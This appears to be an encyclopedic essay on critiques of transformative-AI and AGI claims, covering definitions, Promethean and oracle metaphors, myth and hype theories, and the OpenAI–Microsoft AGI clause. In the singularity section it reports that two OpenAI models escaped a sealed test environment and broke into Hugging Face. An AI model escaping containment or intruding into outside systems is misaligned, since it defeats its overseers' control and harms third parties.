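# Is the promise of transformative AI overstated? Critiques of AI as a Promethean or oracle-like ambition

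## What is claimed for AI, and why is it compared to Prometheus and to an oracle?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people do by thinking, such as translating, writing programs and proving theorems. Most of the systems now in dispute are large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text. Companies have recently turned them into "agents" that carry out long tasks on a computer. Several leaders at the top AI companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, say that machines will soon match or pass human intelligence, or already have, and that society will change as much as it did with farming or the steam engine.

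Critics who call the promise of transformative AI overstated often use Greek stories to explain what is wrong with it. Some compare AI's builders to Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. Others say that users treat AI as the Greeks treated the oracle at Delphi. Critics use the two comparisons to make different complaints. "Overstated" also has several meanings, so a critic can be right in one sense and wrong in another.

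### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means a machine that can do most or all of the intellectual work humans can do. Nobody has settled the definition, and the published ones measure different things.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition sets the standard by the labour market. A system that passes every examination but needs a person to check each step would not qualify, because it is not highly autonomous. The charter also doesn't specify whether nursing and plumbing count as part of this work, and the answer greatly changes what a system must be able to do.

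*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a grid. Its axes are generality, meaning the range of non-physical tasks a system can handle, and performance compared with people. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled human, and a "competent" one reaches the median skilled adult. The "expert" and "virtuoso" levels begin at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper classed ChatGPT as "emerging AGI."

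*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) bases its measure on the psychology of human intelligence. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The measure covers ten equally weighted abilities, including reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on new problems, working memory and speed. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored just under 60%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. A chatbot of 2023 was therefore AGI of the lowest grade, about a quarter of an AGI, or nothing close to one, depending on the definition used.

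Superintelligence is the stronger term. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that plays far better than any human is not superintelligent in this sense, because it excels in only one domain.

Transformative AI, unlike AGI, is defined by its effect on the world. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, introduced the concept in 2016 to describe AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that automated only scientific research might transform society without being general, and an AGI might change little if it cost too much to run or if governments kept it out of hospitals, courts and power stations.

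### The singularity, according to the people building it

The boldest claims of 2026 used an older word, "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a rule stops giving an answer, as 1/x does at zero. The writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge applied the word to technology in a 1993 essay, arguing that once machines exceed human intelligence, the future becomes as unpredictable to us as our affairs are to an animal. The usual account of how this would happen comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". This loop is now called recursive self-improvement. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea of a singularity in 2005 and predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045.

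In January 2026, as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, Musk said on a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he compared to a black hole's event horizon, from which nothing returns (LaPresse, 2026). At the end of the month he made a weaker claim, writing that a social network on which chatbots posted to one another showed "just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026).

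Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed the keynote of Google's developer conference in May with a more careful version of the claim. He said that AGI was "now on the horizon" and that people looking back would realise that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity", in a passage transcribed by the blogger Reece (2026). Hours later he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he took "singularity" to mean "the era that we're in".

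"We are now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast on 25 July. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, noted that he said this days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A year before, Altman wrote in an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" and that it felt less weird than it should. Some readers took the essay as news of a breakthrough and others, Fortune (2025) reported, as "shameless hype".

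In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and found the steps valid, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Musk made the strongest statement two days after the announcement, writing "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," as worded in the headline of El Cronista (2026), *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued that the models were "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research", as quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI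 chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*.

Kurzweil and Altman mean different things by the singularity, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Kurzweil described an unmistakable break, after which nobody can predict progress. Altman describes something that begins while people remain in charge and daily life looks normal, so each new ability can count as another sign of it. Bostrom has offered a reason why they could both be true. He told Business Insider, in remarks repeated in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, that someone who falls into a large black hole notices nothing special on crossing the horizon. If the singularity is similar, an ordinary-looking world is not evidence for or against it.

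The evidence for self-improvement in 2026 was mixed. Axios (2026) reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* that models were beginning to automate research, but that people still chose the research goals, validated the results and ran the computing infrastructure. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement. He said that today's systems do not go on learning from experience, and that working with one is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Hendrycks and colleagues had scored this ability to keep learning at zero.

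### Prometheus and Delphi

The oldest surviving account of Prometheus comes from the Greek poet Hesiod, around 700 BC. Prometheus, a Titan, cheats Zeus over the division of a sacrifice. Zeus withholds fire from humankind in revenge, and Prometheus steals it back in a hollow fennel stalk. Zeus has him chained while an eagle eats his liver, and sends men the first woman, Pandora, who releases the world's evils from a jar. Prometheus creates humans only in later tellings, such as Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, where he shapes the first of them out of earth and water. The tragedy *Prometheus Bound*, which ancient readers credited to Aeschylus, widens his gift to include numbers, writing and medicine. In the play, Prometheus also says that he stopped mortals from foreseeing their doom by planting blind hopes in them, a detail relevant to hype.

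Mary Shelley's subtitle for *Frankenstein* (1818), *The Modern Prometheus*, drew on Prometheus as both the thief of fire and the maker of humans. Her scientist succeeds in making a creature that lives, learns to speak and reads Milton, and the disaster begins when he abandons it. In this tradition, a "Promethean" ambition is the wish to take or create a power once reserved for gods, and making a mind is the clearest case.

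In the first volume of *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956), the German philosopher Günther Anders described "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel before the high quality of the things they have made. His example was a friend who, at an exhibition of new machines, hid his hands behind his back as if they were too clumsy to be seen. Anders thought people were no longer proud of making things, but ashamed that they had been born, while machines could be designed and improved. Someone who feels this shame is also likely to defer to the machine's judgement, which brings Anders's idea close to the image of AI as an oracle.

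At Delphi a priestess, the Pythia, answered questions in the name of the god Apollo and gave no reasons. Herodotus says that Croesus, king of Lydia, first tested several oracles by asking what he was doing on a certain day, and Delphi correctly answered that he was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze pot. He then asked whether to attack Persia and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own empire, and when he complained, the priestess replied that he should have asked which empire was meant. Croesus had tested the oracle on a question he could answer himself, then trusted it on one that nobody could answer, and its reply was vague enough to come true whichever side won.

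Critics of AI use "oracle" to mean a source whose answers people accept on authority, with no way to check or question them. That is narrower than the history supports, because Greeks sometimes argued with Delphi. In 480 BC the Athenians disliked the oracle's first answer about the Persian invasion, asked for another, and debated in the assembly what it meant.

### Hubris, misplaced deference and hype

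The two images feed three objections that writers often run together.

The charge of hubris is that the project may well succeed and that people should not pursue it in this spirit. The main recent example is Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of teaching). The Vatican's notice of the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the letter in which the Catholic Church took up the condition of industrial workers. The date fits what he told the cardinals after his election in 2025, when he warned that AI was part of "another industrial revolution", the same standard used to define transformative AI.

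His image in the encyclical is the tower of Babel. In Genesis, people who share one language set out to build a city and a tower reaching to heaven, to make a name for themselves. God remarks that nothing they propose will now be impossible for them, and then he confuses their speech and scatters them. In this story, the builders' ambition is wrong even though their power is real.

Misplaced deference is the complaint that people trust AI more than they should. Riemer and Peter, who teach at the University of Sydney, blame what they call "anthropomorphic seduction". Because AI systems produce intelligent-sounding text and talk like us, we assume they have minds. They argue that this habit made the Hugging Face break-in sound like an awakening, when it showed a gross failure of security at OpenAI. The objection applies however strong AI becomes, because people can trust a weak system too much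 or hand decisions to a strong one whose answers nobody can check.

Hype is promotion that raises expectations beyond what the evidence supports. A critic who accuses AI's promoters of hype expects that the promised power will not arrive, or will not arrive as advertised.

Critics who accuse AI companies of hubris usually assume that the companies can build something very powerful, which is what critics deny when they call the promise hype. Someone who says that the companies are about to create uncontrollable gods and also that they are selling glorified autocomplete is making claims that undermine each other. A critic can consistently make both charges by condemning the wish to build a god whether or not anyone can do it, though any harm must then come from the attempt itself, through the money spent and the power accumulated along the way. A critic can also be unsure, and say that the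 project will probably disappoint but would be dangerous if it succeeded. That is reasonable, but the probabilities have to add up, so a critic who is 90% confident that the promise is empty has only 10% left for the dangers of its coming true.

### Four meanings of "overstated"

The plainest meaning of "overstated" is that the claim is false. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued this against Musk in November. If superintelligence had arrived, he asked, where was the car that drives itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours, and where was the robot that could match an eight-year-old? Users replied that the teenager had 17 years of training beforehand and that driverless cars already carry passengers. *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (NDTV, 2026) reported both sides. Much of this disagreement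 is about definitions. Bostrom's definition requires superiority in virtually all domains, so one theorem is not enough, however great, and LeCun's examples count. The grid of Morris and colleagues leaves out physical tasks, so his examples mostly don't count there. Wang's reasoning also has a gap, because he assumes a single scale of difficulty when he infers that a system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis is intelligent enough for nearly every other field. Riemer and Peter deny that humans and machines share such a scale.

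A claim can also be right about what will happen but too early about when. According to Electrek (2026), a news site hostile to Musk on this subject, he predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it had not. A missed date is good evidence about the forecaster but much weaker evidence about whether AGI will arrive.

Others object that the claim is too vague to test. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told readers not to take the chief executives seriously, partly because none of them had defined the term. He also wrote that "no matter how you slice it" we are not there yet. These complaints are consistent only if the claim fails on every reasonable reading. Marcus did reject some readings, noting that there is no age of abundance and that people can still switch the systems off. But his argument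 does not rule out Hassabis's reading, in which "singularity" means the era we are in. On that reading, the claim is true by definition and therefore uninformative. Vagueness also makes the promise hard to disprove, which is a large part of what critics mean when they call AGI a myth.

The last possibility is that the companies are right about what AI can do but wrong about its effects. In its account of the singularity claims, Axios cautioned that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because firms must redesign how they work and people must decide when to trust systems that change faster than institutions can evaluate them. Marcus points to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again. Such a critic can accept the Riemann proof and still doubt that an industrial revolution is under way,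 and would be persuaded by changes in what firms produce and whom they employ rather than by test scores.

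## What do critics mean when they call AGI a myth or hype?

Scholars who call AGI a myth usually mean that it is a shared story that gives people a sense of where history is heading and what they should do about it. Unlike the everyday sense of "myth", this one doesn't imply that the story is false, so it leaves open whether AGI will arrive. Some writers intend a stronger claim. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, means that the idea of a general machine intelligence is incoherent.

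The functional critique has a religious, a political and a commercial version. Scholars of religion see the Christian story of salvation and apocalypse in talk about AGI, while political critics ask whose power the story justifies. Sociologists of technology study how a promise attracts money and then binds the people who made it. Many critics combine these charges, but the evidence for them differs. The religious charge rests on similarities between texts, the political one on powerful people's public statements, and the commercial one largely on investments and contracts.

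### Salvation and apocalypse

The historian David Noble traced the religious theme back more than a thousand years in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). On his account, the ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Eriugena held that the "mechanical arts" could help restore the likeness to God that Adam lost in the Fall. Noble followed that idea through medieval monks, Francis Bacon and the Freemasons to the builders of nuclear weapons and spacecraft, and then to AI researchers who hoped to free an immortal mind from the body. Noble objected that people who look for transcendence in machines neglect the ordinary needs that machines could serve.

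In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a closer comparison between popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec and ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as the Book of Revelation. In the ancient texts, believers feel trapped in a corrupt world, expect God to replace it soon with a perfect one, and look forward to receiving purified bodies fit to live there. In the modern books, the corrupt world is biology, with its disease, forgetting and death. Intelligent machines bring the perfect world, and people enter it by copying their minds into computers. Moravec described a robot surgeon that scans a brain layer by layer and replaces each layer with a simulation.

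Similar language is easy to find among the people who made AGI a goal. Ben Goertzel, who did most to popularise the term, wrote in 2010 of "an indefinite lifespan to those who choose to leave biology behind" and of "future magic" beyond present understanding, in passages that Globaia reproduces in its guide to the ideologies around AI. Ilya Sutskever led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*.

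The religious reading is most useful for explaining why certain claims keep appearing together. The same writers have often promised that software will soon write software, that people will stop dying, and that they will settle the galaxy. The first claim doesn't imply the others, but the older story of salvation helps explain why they seem to belong together.

The resemblance still doesn't establish causation. Descriptions of nuclear war also include a sudden end of the world and a few survivors, even though nuclear weapons are real. Noble and Geraci relied mainly on close reading, and a reader looking for apocalypses will choose books that contain them. Geraci also did fieldwork at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute and argued that the popular books bring the field prestige and money. That could be true even if few people in the laboratory expected to live forever.

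Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore avoided some of this selection by choosing the magazines first. For *Imagining the Thinking Machine* (2017), they read what *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* published about AI from the 1940s to the 1970s. Writers described computers in terms borrowed from other fields, especially terms for the human brain and mind, and treated current shortcomings as problems researchers would soon overcome. Natale and Ballatore also counted disputes over whether machines could think as part of the myth, because the arguments kept the thinking machine in public view. A magazine archive can't establish what researchers privately believed or whether the articles affected funding.

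### The comparison with conspiracy theories

Heaven (2025) wrote in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an article for *MIT Technology Review*, that AGI "is a lot like a conspiracy theory". He has reported on AI for more than a decade and watched the idea move from the fringe to the centre of the industry. He calls a machine smarter than humans that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality", rather than a technology. Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, told Heaven that AGI differs from earlier "next big things" such as computers and the internet because those existed when people sold them as the future, whereas "AGI doesn't exist".

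Talk of AGI doesn't closely fit the usual pattern of a conspiracy theory. In *A Culture of Conspiracy* (2003), the political scientist Michael Barkun found three beliefs in nearly all conspiracy thinking: that nothing happens by accident, that nothing is as it seems, and that everything is connected. All three assume a secret group with a plan, but AI companies publish their goal of building AGI in charters and repeat it at product launches. Conspiracy theorists also tend to be outsiders who distrust official institutions, while believers in AGI run some of the world's largest companies and governments listen to them.

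Belief in AGI resembles a conspiracy theory more closely in how believers treat evidence. Altman's gradual version of the singularity lets almost any new ability count as a sign of it, much as a conspiracy theorist reads each news story as confirmation. Musk moved his predicted date for AGI when it passed. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, adds that the milestones for AGI have regularly shifted, from beating the world chess champion to generating text. These shifts are weaker evidence for the comparison than they seem, because machines reached both milestones. When a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, many enthusiasts and sceptics concluded that chess needed less general intelligence than people had thought. Dropping a test because a narrow machine passed it doesn't resemble protecting a belief in the way that moving a date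 after a failed prediction does.

Conspiracy theories also mostly explain the past. AGI is a prediction, so the passage of time can prove it wrong in a way that it can't for a theory about hidden archives. These differences leave belief in AGI close to religious prophecy, which also has an expected date, signs and believers. One of Heaven's own experts, the anthropologist of religion Jeremy Cohen, makes a similar connection. In a passage highlighted by HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025), he spoke of "magical thinking" in the popular idea of AGI and linked it to the "religious imaginaries" of conspiracy thinking. Heaven's reporting and interviews can show how insiders and experts see the belief, but not how common its stranger forms are.

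### What the story justifies

Political critics care more about how people use the AGI story than about where it came from. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, gave the fullest list of these uses in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. The institute called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", meaning that the goal is so grand and abstract that it takes priority over every other aim.

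The institute's clearest example comes from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by arguing that humans are not set up to coordinate on climate change and that AGI therefore offers the best chance of solving it. By this reasoning, using more electricity in data centres brings the solution sooner. AI Now objects that this hides the political work of cutting emissions and rehousing people. It also observes that promoters of AGI do not explain how their solution would work, which earlier promoters of quick technical fixes at least had to do.

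The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager. Someone weighing a project goes ahead if its benefit B, multiplied by its probability of success p, is greater than its cost C. If B is unlimited, pB exceeds any finite cost, however small p is, so objections about carbon, money or labour can never change the decision. This criticism doesn't apply to a promoter who gives a finite estimate of the benefit and a mechanism for producing it.

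AI Now lists other uses of the story. Companies use it to raise investment. Governments can treat the race to AGI as having its own momentum and so avoid regulating the systems already in use. American officials under both Biden and Trump used the story to justify helping domestic firms stay ahead of competitors. It also lets technologists outrank people on their own subjects, such as nurses who want a say over AI in patient care or parents who oppose facial recognition in classrooms. The institute cites a case in which researchers claimed in *Nature* that an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials, and two materials chemists then criticised the work for overlooking systematic errors.

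This evidence consists of public statements, policies and press reports. It shows that powerful people cite AGI to justify their actions, which is AI Now's main point, but not that they would have acted differently without it. A company with paying customers has reason to build data centres even if nobody there mentions AGI, and governments subsidised computing long before the term existed. The institute also argues that large models can only reflect and remix what humans have made, but its survey of interests can't support that claim about the technology.

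In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing term for various kinds of automation. They say managers use the aura around it to justify replacing workers with cheaper and worse services, and companies use it to excuse taking people's writing and art without payment. *The Myth of AGI*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that definitions of AGI vary in ways that suit the finances of the organisations trying to build it, or the mystique of fringe ideologies. It notes that Mark Zuckerberg admitted he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition".

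The variety of AGI definitions alone is poor evidence that the people offering them are self-interested. Psychologists have argued for a century over what intelligence is, and most of them had no financial stake in the answer. It would be far better evidence if someone's definition changed when their financial interests did.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, traces the goal of building AGI to a group of related movements. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements share members and, to different degrees, a hope that technology will remake humanity and fill the far future with flourishing minds. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the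 word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. They say that the bundle is used to justify devoting resources to imagined future people while workers and marginalised groups are being harmed now.

Gebru and Torres document real ties of money and friendship in their genealogy. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who has funded work on existential risk, invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic. But people can share a funder or an intellectual ancestor and want opposite things. The acronym TESCREAL covers both Goertzel, who opposes regulating AGI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the rationalist writer who wants to shut AGI research down. Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on shared ancestry. Engineers normally test a system against a statement of what it is for. A system meant to do anything has no such statement, so nobody can say what would count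 as adequate testing, and its builders avoid a standard that applies to bridges and drugs.

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025) that warnings about a machine that may escape control make the executives who issue them look like the only people competent to manage it. This, he argues, draws attention away from surveillance and from software that already supervises workers. AI Now likewise holds that those most vocal about existential risk have sped up the industry. The historian Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism, like these warnings, that spreads promoters' inflated claims. O'Sullivan's essay is an interpretation, and testing it would require checking whether regulators who heard more about extinction did less about surveillance.

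### From a promise to an obligation

The commercial version of the critique has a worked-out mechanism, which the Dutch sociologists of technology Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described in the 1990s as a promise-requirement cycle. It begins when someone points to a technical opportunity and promises results. If others find the promise credible, funders and firms include it in their plans and give the researchers money and time, without requiring useful results for a while. Accepting this support turns the promise into a list of problems that the researchers are obliged to solve, and rivals who dislike the promise feel that they must join in or fall behind. Partial results then support a new and usually larger promise.

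One of van Lente and Rip's cases was membrane technology. Chemists and engineers had worked separately on various filters until "membrane technology" gave their work a common name. A field formed once funders believed it existed. AGI can likewise serve as an umbrella term that gives people working on mathematics, robots and chatbots a common goal.

OpenAI's history follows the steps closely. When it announced a partnership with Microsoft in 2019, it said that its work "requires a lot of capital for computational power" and that it planned to raise the money by licensing its "pre-AGI technologies" (quoted by the programmer Willison, 2026, in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The term "pre-AGI" treats the products as steps to something else. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership in January 2023, and in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion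 from investors led by SoftBank (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025, *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*). Six months later, OpenAI (2025) announced that it had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft.

This cycle doesn't require anyone to lie. A researcher can believe the promise, an investor can doubt it and still invest because others will, and a government can back it for fear of China. The pattern is also old in AI. Rehak points out that the 1955 proposal that introduced the term "artificial intelligence" was a request for research funds. But the cycle that van Lente and Rip found in historical case studies describes how both successful and failed technologies got their funding, so the fact that AGI has gone through it several times is little evidence of whether AGI will succeed or fail.

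Belsunces Gonçalves, a researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, argues that AGI is a special case of hype. Ordinary hype is about a product and fades when the product disappoints, a rise and fall that the consultancy Gartner draws as a curve. In what he calls deep hype, the promised transformation is so far off and involves so many unknowns that almost nobody can check the promise now. People are therefore never quite disappointed, and investment continues. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty and regards the first four in the table below as built into the technology and the other five as questions about its consequences.

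| Uncertainty | What remains open | An example from Belsunces Gonçalves |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | What "general" means | Most AGI papers do not define "general purpose" |
| Application | What people will use AGI for | Hassabis hopes for cures, new energy sources and travel to the stars |
| Temporal | When it will arrive | Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, gave even odds in 2011 for AGI by 2028 |
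| Value | How it will make money | Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profits |
| Governance | Who will control it | Altman warned the US Senate about AI while leading the company that builds it |
| Economic | What will happen to prices and jobs | Altman expects the price of many goods to "eventually fall dramatically" |
| Geopolitical | Which countries will gain | Analysts at Rand, a military think tank, compare AGI to nuclear technology |
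| Existential | Whether humanity will flourish or die | Goertzel foresees mind uploading, and Yudkowsky foresees extinction |
| Ethical | What people owe the future | The investor Marc Andreessen calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" |

The list explains how one word can attract people who want incompatible things. A pharmaceutical investor, a general and a philosopher worried about extinction can all find a reason to care about AGI, and if one hope fails, the others remain. A narrower promise, such as a new form of insulin, has no other hopes to sustain interest if it fails.

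Even so, several of the table's examples count against the description "nearly impossible to verify". Anyone can check Legg's forecast in 2028. Belsunces Gonçalves also cites the 2024 claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though Amodei hedged that it might take much longer. Much of the temporal uncertainty consists of different people giving different dates, which could also be honest disagreement. Deep hype would be easier to establish by following one person's forecasts over many years and checking whether the predicted date moves back a year with each year that passes.

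Belsunces Gonçalves illustrates theory with statements he selected, so the paper can show how the pieces might fit together but not how often they do. Its history is imprecise in places. He says an open letter calling for a pause in AI training came six days after Altman's Senate appearance on 16 May 2023, but dates the letter to 22 March. He also credits the term AGI to Goertzel and a co-editor in 2007, which suits his argument that it came from a political fringe hostile to the state. AI Now dates the term to 1997, when the physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a paper on the military dangers of new technologies. Belsunces Gonçalves also states outright that AGI is not technically feasible, but an analysis of speeches cannot establish that.

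### The AGI clause

OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft show how a loose definition of AGI can give partners opposite interests when money depends on it. Under the early terms, Microsoft had commercial rights to OpenAI's technology only until AGI was achieved. OpenAI's non-profit board had the power to decide when that happened, using the charter's standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. An early declaration would free OpenAI from its largest partner, while a late one would protect Microsoft's investment.

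*The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, published by The Decoder, summarises a report by The Information that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft added a condition to the charter's standard for AGI. The systems also had to be capable of earning the maximum returns due to early investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Critics treated the condition as proof that AGI was only ever about money, but it looks more like protection for Microsoft in case OpenAI suddenly declared that it had achieved AGI. It is still a strange measure of intelligence, because a very profitable advertising system might pass while a system that cured cancer and was free to everyone would fail.

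The October 2025 agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, whose word had previously been enough. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights. But less now depended on the definition, because Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. In a joint statement in February 2026, which Willison quotes, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same".

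The clause disappeared two months later. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the quoted phrase that the clause had been removed, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported its removal.

On 3 September OpenAI released its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it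 a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from The New Stack reproduced by the technology writer Siegler. Under the terms in force that February, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, with revenue payments at stake, but by September it would have had no financial cost.

The charter's definition did not change. OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks, GDPval, covers 44 occupations and comes closer to that definition than most benchmarks do. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the company gave no GDPval score in Astra's launch announcement or safety documentation. It concedes that the omission doesn't disprove AGI, and that a high score would not have proved it, since the test uses single tasks rather than whole jobs.

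This sequence is the best evidence for the commercial critique because it shows the definition of AGI changing along with the money that depended on it. While a declaration of AGI had financial consequences, the companies tied the term to a profit figure and then to a panel's judgment. Once those consequences were gone, an executive could announce AGI as a personal feeling. The sequence doesn't show that anyone removed the clause in order to make the announcement. Both companies had other reasons to simplify the deal, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers.

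### Moore's law and the defence of shared expectations

Defenders of AGI as a goal can accept much of this account but deny that it is a criticism. Large engineering projects need thousands of people to work towards something that does not exist yet, and those people coordinate through a shared expectation. The defenders' standard example is Moore's law.

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year, and he predicted that this would continue for ten more years. In 1975 he changed the rate to a doubling every two years. No law of physics required this. From the 1990s, the semiconductor industry published roadmaps that set out what each part of a chip would have to achieve by which year to keep up the trend. Entries in red marked what nobody yet knew how to manufacture. A firm that needed years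 to develop a machine for printing circuits could design it for chips that no one could make yet, trusting that everyone else was working to the same date. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy. It was a myth in the functional sense, even though the industry did go on to make the chips.

Moore's law shows that a shared story can attract investment and still have something real behind it. But it offers less support for AGI, because Moore's law gave each supplier a measurable target and a deadline, and a company could not meet its target by redefining a transistor. An engineer can't work out what to build next from the goal of AGI alone.

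The closer equivalent in AI is the "scaling laws" that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. They measured a language model's loss, which is its error in predicting the next piece of text, and found that it fell smoothly as they increased the model's size, data and computing power. When data and computing power were not limiting factors, loss was proportional to N raised to the power −0.076, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model. Doubling a model's size therefore cut its loss by about 5%. This gain was small but predictable, which gave companies a reason to order chips years ahead. Belsunces Gonçalves cites the paper as one of the verifiable results that lent the AGI story credibility.

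AI Now replies that coordination also has drawbacks. A rule that more computing power brings better models favours the few companies that already own the computers, and it draws money away from approaches that might need less computing power. The scaling laws also describe only how well a model predicts text, not when AI might cure cancer or end scarcity, so a company that wanted to promise those things to investors had to rely on claims about AGI.

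## If AGI talk works as a myth and serves its makers, are the claims false?

AGI's promoters could be right about the technology even if the critics are right that AGI is a shared story that brings those promoters money and influence. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail, and later experiments confirmed the ring.

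In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis invented a character called Ezekiel Bulver to mock a common version of the mistake. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together always longer than the third. His mother replies that he only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume his opponents are wrong and explain what made them so silly. A critic who says "they only claim AGI is near because it sells" does the same thing, unless they have separately shown that AGI isn't near.

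### Debunking arguments

The origin of a belief can still be a reason to doubt it. The philosopher Richard Joyce asked readers to imagine learning that someone had slipped them a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Napoleon did lose, but someone who believes it only because of the pill should stop being sure until they have looked it up. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Korman's *Debunking arguments* (2019) describes such arguments about morality, religion, colour and time. In each, someone reasons from a premise about what does or doesn't explain a belief to a negative judgement about whether people are justified in holding it, though the belief could still be true.

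Philosophers disagree about when a belief's origin undermines it. One test is whether the person would have held the belief even if it were false. Another is whether the belief is suitably connected to the truth. Korman and Locke, in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, favour the second test but accept that a crude version fails because it would rule out beliefs about the future.

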